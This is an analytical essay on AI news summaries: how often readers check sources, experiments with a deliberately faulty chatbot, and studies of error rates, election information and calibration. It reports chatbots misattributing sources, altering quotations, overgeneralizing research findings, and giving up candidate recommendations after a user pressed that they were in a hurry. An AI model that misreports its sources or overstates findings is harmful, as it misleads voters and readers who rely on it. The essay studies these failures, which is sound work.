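Many readers have probably misunderstood the survey's result on how often people click through to the original news source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news but only 4% regularly click through to the sources, which sounds like blind faith.

The two percentages have different bases. The 4% is a share of everyone who answered the question in 27 markets, and only 9% of those people used chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 gives about 44% of users, which is approximate because the figures are rounded. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the report's own figure of 42%. So more than two in five people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through.

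Comparisons between platforms have the same problem. Across the same 27 markets, 19% of respondents said they always or often click through from search engines and 17% from social media, but far more people use those for news than use chatbots. National figures also mislead, because chatbot use differs between countries. In South Korea 8% of respondents click through regularly, compared with 1% in the UK, but 14% of Koreans use chatbots for news and only 4% of Britons do. The gap is smaller among users, at roughly 57% and 25%, though the British figure is very rough because it is calculated from a rounded 1%.

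The 42% probably overstates how much people check. The Reuters Institute warns that people misremember their habits and like to sound conscientious. Readers who click through to an article also haven't checked the summary unless they compare the two. Of the chatbot users who click through, 51% said they do so because they want more detail. They were more likely than search or social media users to say that they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source, which suggests that some of them have doubts.

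### What browsing records show

Records of actual behavior give a much lower figure. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 US adults let an app record their browsing during March 2025. Pew reran their 68,879 different Google searches in April and found an AI Overview on 18% of the results pages. The typical overview was 67 words long, a little more than three times the length of the rental summary.

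People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because Pew collected only the first three links in each AI Overview. It also looked only at the next page a person visited, so it would have missed anyone who found the source through a second search. But correcting for these problems would not bring the figure close to 42%.

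Both figures can be correct, since one counts people and the other counts visits. Pew's panel searched for everything from recipes to football scores, and someone might always open the sources for news but never for anything else. The panel was also using Google in one country in 2025, not chatbots in 27 countries. Still, the claim that 42% of chatbot users regularly check their news needs support from browsing records.

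Pew's data don't establish that the AI Overview caused the drop from 15% to 8%, because Google shows AI Overviews more often for some kinds of searches than others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word and for 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types only "airbnb" probably wants to reach the site and will click through to it regardless of what else is on the page, whereas someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound needs only one number. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, an August 2026 paper with the same figures, makes no causal claim for this reason. Leaving without a click is common in any case. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of Google searches end without a visit to another site.

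A later field experiment compared people who saw AI Overviews in Google's results with people who did not. Agarwal and Sen, who describe it on ProMarket, had participants install a browser extension that removed the summaries for some of them and left the page unchanged for others. More than 1,000 people in the United States took part over two weeks, according to *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, from the Indian School of Business. Where an AI Overview appeared, it cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%.

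Pew's drop from 15% to 8% is a fall of about 47%, so most of the gap could well be a real effect of the summaries, though the two samples differ too much for an exact comparison. Agarwal and Sen also found no change in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how often they left immediately. So the people who still clicked showed no sign of reading more carefully than before.

### Doubting without checking

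A reader who doesn't click may be acting reasonably. By the rule for when checking is worth the time, most summaries don't justify ten minutes of it. Clicks also don't show what the reader believed. Someone who reads a summary and leaves may have accepted it or treated it as a rumor.

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults from July and August 2026, found that only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 49% had little or no confidence in it. Yet 46% expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand. Only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. People who distrust a summary and find it hard to check have a fairly good reason not to check it, as long as they don't rely on it.

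Polls can't easily show whether people rely on AI news summaries, because people may express doubts about AI in general and still accept the answer in front of them. The way to find out is to give people a wrong answer and see what they do with it.

### What people do with a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward. Participants answered seven short puzzles of the kind psychologists use to see whether people stop to think. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

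Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random selection of puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

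This is the share of puzzles that people answered correctly:

| Experiment and condition | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: in the laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3: no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3: reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points and a faulty one lowered it by 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If people did as well on those puzzles as the group working alone, the wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points when people did use the chatbot.

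Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of forming their own. Some of the evidence doesn't justify so harsh a name. People who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the faulty chatbot always gave the answer that comes to mind first, so many of those who "followed" it would have written the same thing without it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm than the 79.8%, because it compares people who had the faulty chatbot with people who had none.

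Access to the chatbot helped on average, although it was wrong about half the time. If the chatbot is right a share p of the time, expected accuracy in the first experiment is 31.5 + 39.5p percent, which exceeds the 45.8% people scored without it when p is above 0.36. The threshold is low because the puzzles were designed to trip people up. Still, it shows why deferring to a machine can be sensible for someone whose own guess would be worse, and Shaw and Nave agree that deference isn't irrational in itself.

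The effect on confidence is more worrying. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, while their accuracy was only about 5 points higher. Receiving more wrong answers did not significantly change chatbot users' confidence.

#### Hurry

The second experiment is closest to the voter's situation. Half of the participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. In the table, the last two columns for this experiment cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice, so they show larger changes in accuracy than the other rows. Among these people, those in a hurry got 71.3% of puzzles right with a correct chatbot and only about one in eight right with a faulty one. Unhurried people with no chatbot got 46.9% right.

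People under time pressure were less likely to catch the chatbot's mistakes. In the combined data, people who had consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, but under time pressure they did so only 6.2% of the time. Time pressure didn't make people use the chatbot more often. They used it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people with no time limit.

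#### Rewards and feedback

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without rewards or feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

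Even so, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and with a faulty chatbot they still did much worse than people who had the same rewards and no chatbot (45.5% against 64.2%). The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, because participants received both or neither. The difference matters a lot for news, because a publisher could remind readers that a vote is important, but nobody tells a voter a few seconds after they read a summary that it left out a review.

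People who scored higher on a quick intelligence test were less likely to follow a faulty chatbot, and those who said they trusted AI were more likely to. If that carries over to news, the 44% of chatbot users who trust what they read there are less likely than other users to notice a mistake.

### Why news may be different

This result may not carry over to news summaries. The puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, so a suspicious participant can add up the prices of the bat and the ball and know within seconds that the chatbot is wrong. But a voter who reads that "short-term rentals raise rents by 2%" can't tell from the claim alone that the study's range reaches zero. The voter would have to find and open the right page.

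The experiments may understate how readily readers accept mistakes in the news, because people who skip a check that takes ten seconds and nearly always works are unlikely to make one that takes ten minutes and often fails. But skipping the ten-minute check is often the right decision, which is usually not true of the ten-second check, at least when people are paid for correct answers. So readers who don't check a news summary could be lazy or have good reasons not to.

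The chatbot in these experiments was also designed to be wrong about half the time. Real summarizers are wrong less often, so a habit of accepting their claims does less damage on average. The habit may also be harder to break, because a reader who rarely sees a mistake has little reason to look for one.

Readers also bring strong opinions to some news stories that they wouldn't bring to a puzzle about the price of a ball. A landlord who reads that short-term rentals raise rents may object at once, while a tenant may be pleased and read no further. Prior beliefs could therefore protect some readers from a false summary and make others reject a true one, and the puzzles can't show either effect. Shaw and Nave note that their puzzles test one kind of reasoning in a controlled setting, and that people who use AI every day might learn when to doubt it.

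The experiments are good evidence that people often accept confident wrong answers they could have caught, but we can't infer from them how often this happens with news summaries.

### Learning less from the same facts

Reading a summary can have drawbacks even when the summary is accurate. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments, online and in the laboratory, with 10,462 people. They compared learning about a topic from an AI-written synthesis with learning about it from ordinary web links. The AI group reported shallower knowledge, even when both groups had received the same core facts. Adding live links to the synthesis didn't remove the difference.

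Their explanation is that people learn more from a page of links because they have to choose among the links, notice where they differ and combine what they find, whereas a synthesis does this for the reader.

People's sense of how deeply they have learned something is a weak measure, but the researchers also had participants write advice on the topic for someone else. Another 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. They found the AI group's advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025). PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the writers' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People with a real stake in the subject might work harder, whichever tool they use.

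The rental voter would lose more understanding than knowledge. They could learn from a summary that one study found a 2% difference. If they had opened four of the articles, they might also have noticed that three were the same report, or wondered why the landlords' study reached a different result. They would need that kind of understanding to say what would happen in a city with many spare rooms.

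The experiments compare a synthesis with a web search that people did carry out, but the voter wasn't going to open four articles. A reader with three minutes would often otherwise read only a headline or nothing at all. Shallow knowledge of the rental measure may be worse than what an evening's reading would provide and still much better than voting with none. The finding should concern people who could have done the reading but relied on the summary instead. There may be quite a few of them, since the keenest news readers are also the heaviest users of chatbots for news.

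### Before the midterms

Relatively few Americans had used AI, or planned to, for questions about the November 2026 midterms. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Fewer had used it, or planned to, to find out how to vote (12%), find out how to register (10%), or decide whom to vote for (10%). These figures combine past use with intended use, so actual use may have been lower.

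Actual use may also have been higher, since some people who search for a candidate's name and read the AI Overview at the top wouldn't think of that as using AI. Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower figures. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research in which 15% of respondents said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for friends, family or colleagues.

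In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. About 23% use them to learn more about a current issue, and 24% use them to fact-check something they saw online or heard from someone. Similarly, a third of chatbot news users in the Reuters Institute's survey had asked whether a source was reliable. Using a chatbot as the check takes almost no time, which makes it attractive under the checking rule, but it helps only if the chatbot catches errors and doesn't add its own.

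## How often do AI summaries misreport the news?

The checking rule requires an error rate, which the voter has no practical way to measure alone. Broadcasters, nonprofits and a company that rates news sites have tried to measure it by asking chatbots questions and counting the bad answers. Their results range from about 6% to 90%, largely because they counted different things.

### The broadcasters' study

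The best-known figure, 45%, comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 news questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at each broadcaster then rated the answers, 2,709 in all. Some also rated answers to local questions, which brought the total above 3,000.

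The journalists checked each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and any slant that its source did not have. On each point they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), describes a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. The 45% figure counts answers with at least one significant issue on any point. Including lesser issues raises it to 81%.

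Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind* (2025), goes further than the ratings support when its full title puts the share of answers that misrepresent the news at 45%. Some of the answers counted in that 45% had no serious fault except a missing or useless link, and an answer without links can still be correct.

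In the checking rule, a wrong fact raises e, the chance of an error that matters, whereas a missing link mainly makes checking slower or less likely to work. Counting only problems with accuracy and context, e was between 20% (if the same answers had both problems) and 34% (if no answer had both). The rental voter's threshold was one third for a ten-minute check and 24% for a check of flexible length, so on these figures a quick check might have been worthwhile, but a long one hardly ever would have been.

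But the rate varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 40% on whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator and 46% on how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs. A question about a rental cap is more like the tariff question than the World Cup one. If e was 46%, a ten-minute check was worth 0.46 × 0.5 × 60, or nearly 14 minutes, so the voter should have made it.

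Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Nearly all of the gap between Gemini and the others came from sourcing. Rates of significant accuracy issues were similar across the four products, from 18% to 22%.

Gemini linked to no specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited a source wrongly or in a way nobody could verify. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, for example, Gemini attributed several claims to CBC News and listed five links, none of them to CBC. The test may have caused this. Every question came with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded by naming the source without using it. People who don't include such a request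 might see fewer false credits.

### What the errors look like

The toolkit sorts the faults by type, with examples from the broadcasters' tests.

- **Wrong facts.** Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.
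- **Outdated facts.** In May 2025 Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.
- **Opinion given as fact.** Copilot stated that NATO membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history". It had taken this from an interview with a Czech politician, whom it did not mention.
- **Missing context.** ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The source explained that only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge, so the share was 86% of the events that could be assessed, not 11% of all events.
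- **Altered quotations.** A British union leader had complained of "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000. Perplexity put "drastic pay reductions" inside the quotation marks.

Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with those quotations. The toolkit also covers overgeneralization. For example, ChatGPT gave the UK's seven cases of bird flu as the total for the UK and Europe.

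A careful reader could catch the mistake about the pope, because the answer contradicts itself. The weather figure has no such contradiction. Every number in the sentence comes from the source, so a reader would have to open the page to learn that 190 of the events had never been assessed.

### Six months of improvement

The BBC had run a similar study on its own, using answers from December 2024, and published it in February 2025. Comparing only the BBC's ratings, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a bigger drop than chance would easily produce. The BBC changed some details of the method between rounds. It also switched from paid or business versions of three of the products to free ones, which if anything should have made the later answers worse.

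The largest improvements were in separating opinion from fact, where serious problems fell from 12% to 3%, and in providing context, where they fell from 22% to 13%. Serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity improved in accuracy.

The assistants had also almost stopped refusing to answer. They refused 3% of questions in the BBC's first round and 0.5% in the international one. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found a bigger change in its own tests. Chatbots failed to respond to 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and to none a year later. Over the same year, the share of prompts that drew a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Among prompts the chatbots answered, the share rose from about 26% to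 35%. So roughly half of the apparent increase in false claims could have come from chatbots attempting questions they used to turn down.

### How far to trust the 45%

The raters worked for the organizations whose journalism the assistants were using. Those organizations have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their material, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Some of the complaints were also about small differences in wording. A Spanish journalist objected that ChatGPT had described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" when the source suggested that he lacked "preparation".

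Still, some of the errors were about plain facts, such as who the pope is. Gemini also wrongly stated that Swedish television had criticized Orbán, which the broadcaster is well placed to check. A more serious weakness is that the broadcasters rated only AI answers. If they had mixed in summaries written by journalists, without telling the raters which were which, we would know how much of the 45% (or the 81%) comes from a standard that people also fail to meet.

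The EBU and BBC chose free versions because most people use those, so the study fairly describes what ordinary readers saw in mid-2025 but is a poor guide to the best that the technology could do. The products it tested are also now old. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, while *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, published by the think tank ISD in September 2026, tested GPT-5.5. The EBU said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Only a repeat with the same questions and scale could show how much the 45% figure has changed.

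### Foreign propaganda

Chatbots did better in a later test that NPR, the American public radio network, ran with NewsGuard after taking part in the broadcasters' study. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each story. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

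NPR counted an answer as debunking a story only if it corrected the reader at the start, analyzed the claim or its source accurately, and ended with the right conclusion. Chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers shows why NPR looked at how an answer began. Asked whether thousands of them had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report; the story came from a video made to look like its work. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and a reader with only a minute to spare would probably have stopped before then.

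Unusually, the test compares AI answers with what people would otherwise have used. NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically, and an AI answer as failing only if it didn't challenge the story at all. By these standards, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries above those results failed more often.

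This standard was generous to search engines, because one sound link among several bad ones was enough to pass, even if most people would never open it. The chatbots' advantage is probably larger in practice. The summaries' poor results are harder to interpret, because a person who sees a bad summary can also open the links below it, though Pew's browsing records suggest that few would.

Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions and Google for all but three, so the products weren't tested on quite the same questions.

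Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. Microsoft replied that its answers were based on search results. After NPR shared failed questions with Microsoft, those questions stopped producing summaries. This protects people who later ask the same questions, but it is little evidence of how Microsoft's summaries will handle new false stories.

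Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and summarize them, because the second answer is usually better. His advice comes from experience rather than a published measurement, but it takes so little time that even the rental voter could follow it.

### Voting rules

Questions about how to vote have definite answers, but States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines and mail-ballot procedures differ between states and counties and change with every election. An AI system can easily find a page that is correct for another state or year.

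Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe tests of seven products before the November 2026 midterms: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode. The testers used questions that Google's autocomplete suggests. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

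Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Choosing a different product could therefore reduce a voter's risk of being misled more than careful reading could, although few voters would have known which one to choose.

McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) later also reported the companies' replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the testers had done some of their work through its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared the interface with the website and found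 similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

OpenAI's reply was about a separate experiment, in which NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five declined at first, but four produced lists after two or three prompts, often after NPR said the user was "in a hurry". OpenAI said that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way, but many voters are in a hurry and may well say so.

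### Why the rates don't compare

The tests can't support the conclusion that serious errors fell from 45% in 2025 to 14% in 2026. Two more tests help show why. ISD asked chatbots general questions about voting. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots and reported separate results for elections.

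| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, mid-2025 | General news | Any fault that could materially mislead, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| NPR, July 2026 (chatbots) | False stories spread by foreign states | Not fully debunking the story | About 25% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October 2026 | Voting logistics | A stated fact wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
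| Same | Same | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| ISD, September 2026 | Voting, in English | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| Same | Same | Could mislead and affect the ability to vote | 12% |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Same | Same | Failing on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

In each of the last three studies, changing the definition changed the rate by a factor of more than two, with the same products and questions. The choice of questions also matters. NPR used stories that propagandists had designed to deceive, while the nonprofit used queries that voters commonly type into Google.

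Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. Xu and colleagues found that 2.7% of the claims in AI Overviews were contradicted. If errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 24% chance of containing at least one contradicted claim. Other studies, including one of AI Overviews that The New York Times commissioned, count citations that don't support the answer.

For the rental voter, the figures for answers that could mislead are probably the most useful, because e counts only errors that matter. But those figures come from questions about when and how to vote, where an official page gives the correct answer. None of these tests measured how often a summary of mixed evidence leaves out the independent review.

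### What the voter would have read instead

To decide whether to use a summary, readers need to know both its error rate and how good the alternative is. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made this point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), noting that most voters won't spend hours in the county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have sent voters to an internet search, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate.

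Readers can check a registration deadline on the election office's own page, which takes perhaps two minutes to find and is almost always right. With e at 5.9% and d close to 1, checking is worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than 34 minutes to avoid getting the deadline wrong. Most people who intend to vote would, so the official page is the better choice for them, whichever chatbot they use.

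On other questions, readers who avoid AI summaries can find the same error elsewhere. In October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been inventing survey results. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reported that the firm's numbers had reached AI answers about 15 midterm races. The numbers had also reached The New York Times and Decision Desk HQ, which collect polls for readers.

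Local ballot measures are a harder case because there may be little reliable coverage of them. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, but those asking about ballot measures and judicial races were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding how to vote. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. So people may rely on chatbots most for the contests where the answers are least reliable. Voters using a search engine would find the same thin coverage and have to sort through it themselves.

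## How should a summary convey how sure it is?

These tests measure error rates for whole products, so a voter who knows that 9 claims in 100 are wrong still can't tell which 9. A common response is to print, under every answer, a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

### Flags and general warnings

Suppose a summarizer makes 100 claims and 9 are wrong. A reader who takes the general warning seriously will give each claim a 9% chance of being wrong. Under the checking rule, with the rental voter's numbers, a ten-minute check is worthwhile only when that chance is above one third, so the reader should check nothing.

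Now suppose the summarizer instead flags the 15 claims it has least support for, and 6 of those 15 are wrong. The number of errors hasn't changed, but the reader's position has:

| | Claims | Wrong | Error rate | Expected gain from a ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 100 | 9 | 9% | 2.7 minutes |
| Flagged claims | 15 | 6 | 40% | 12 minutes |
| Claims without a flag | 85 | 3 | 3.5% | 1.1 minutes |

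Only the flagged claims are worth spending ten minutes each to check. Flags also help readers who never check anything, because they can rely on the other 85 claims and treat the flagged ones as unconfirmed.

This benefit is easily lost. If the summarizer had needed 18 flags to catch the same 6 errors, exactly one third of the flagged claims would be wrong, and checking them would no longer be worthwhile. A summarizer that flags half its claims to be safe is barely more useful than the general warning. Flags are therefore worth having only if the system's confidence predicts its mistakes fairly well.

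### Measuring calibration

A summarizer is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true. If it gives many claims an 80% chance of being true, about 80% of them should be true.

One common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts claims into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |a − s|

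Here N is the total number of claims, n is the number in a bin, a is the share of those that are true, and s is their average stated confidence. Suppose a summarizer makes ten claims. It gives five of them 90% confidence, and four of those are true. It gives the other five 60%, and two are true. The gaps between stated confidence and the share that are true are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, where zero is a perfect score.

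The Brier score uses no bins. It takes the squared distance between each stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability that a claim is true, and o is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. In the same example, a true claim at 90% scores 0.01 and a false one scores 0.81. At 60%, a true claim scores 0.16 and a false one scores 0.36. The ten scores add up to 2.25, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.225, where lower is better.

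A summarizer could instead give all ten claims 60% confidence. Six of them are true, so its ECE is zero, even though its confidence doesn't help readers tell the true claims from the false ones. Its Brier score reflects this and is slightly worse, at 0.24. A general warning that 9% of the claims are wrong has the same defect. The warning is perfectly calibrated, and so are flags that give the flagged claims a 60% chance of being true and the rest 96.5%. But the Brier score improves from 0.082 with the warning to 0.065 with the flags.

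The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, a forecaster who states 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21, and one who states 100% receives 0.30. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

### What the confidence should match

A summary can be calibrated to the truth, to the doubts its sources express, or to how sure its readers should end up, and it can succeed at one of these without the others. For example, a summary that says "Short-term rentals raise rents by 2%" omits the uncertainty in a study that gave a range of 0% to 4%. A summary that included the range could still be too confident about the effect in the city if the study was badly designed, because the range covers only chance variation in the data. Even a summary that got all this right could mislead a reader who takes "may" to mean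 "probably does".

Truth is the hardest of these standards to apply to a contested issue, such as the effect of rentals on rents, because testers have no settled answer to check a summary against. They can look up what the sources express, and they can ask readers how sure they are.

### How summaries lose their sources' doubts

Research papers usually state the limits of their findings, but summaries often leave those limits out. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles they summarized. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek, the last three tested in March 2025.

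The researchers looked for overgeneralization, in which a summary extends a result from the patients in a trial to patients in general, restates a past-tense result as a present-tense fact, or turns a finding into a recommendation. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, in a sentence that gave no dose, duration or comparison.

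Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When models summarized the same abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, as did 89 of LLaMA 3.3's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Across the whole study, the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those that experts had written of the 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). They call this "nearly five times more likely" in the abstract, but the ratio between the percentages is smaller than the ratio between the odds. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the same odds ratio would mean that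 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the share.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made their summaries worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion (1.90 times, interval 1.11 to 3.26). The share of summaries with broad conclusions rose from 65% to 80% for ChatGPT-4o and from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek, though it fell from 31% to 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they haven't tested that explanation.

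Their strict standard counts even a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase" as a broader claim. They didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, so some of the changes wouldn't mislead anyone. The human summaries came from specialists writing for other doctors, and journalists or university press officers might have done no better than the models.

#### Newer models

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested newer systems for a similar fault, though in long research reports rather than summaries of single papers. They call it smoothing: the system draws a conclusion from several sources that is firmer or broader than the sources together support. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that qualified or contradicted it. An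 AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. These are the results for the largest set of questions:

| System | Scored 3 or more (material smoothing) | Scored 4 or more (severe) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The exact rates are uncertain, because when a person rescored a sample of the claims, only 62% of those the judge had scored 3 or higher reached that level again. The order of the systems is still interesting, because Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarizing science in 2025. Claude may still be good at summarizing single papers, which is a different task, but a reader who followed that advice for a question with many sources could have done better with a competitor.

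Smoothing was worse for questions that asked which of two things was more promising, apparently because such questions presuppose a winner. A voter's question about whether to support a rental cap is of much the same kind.

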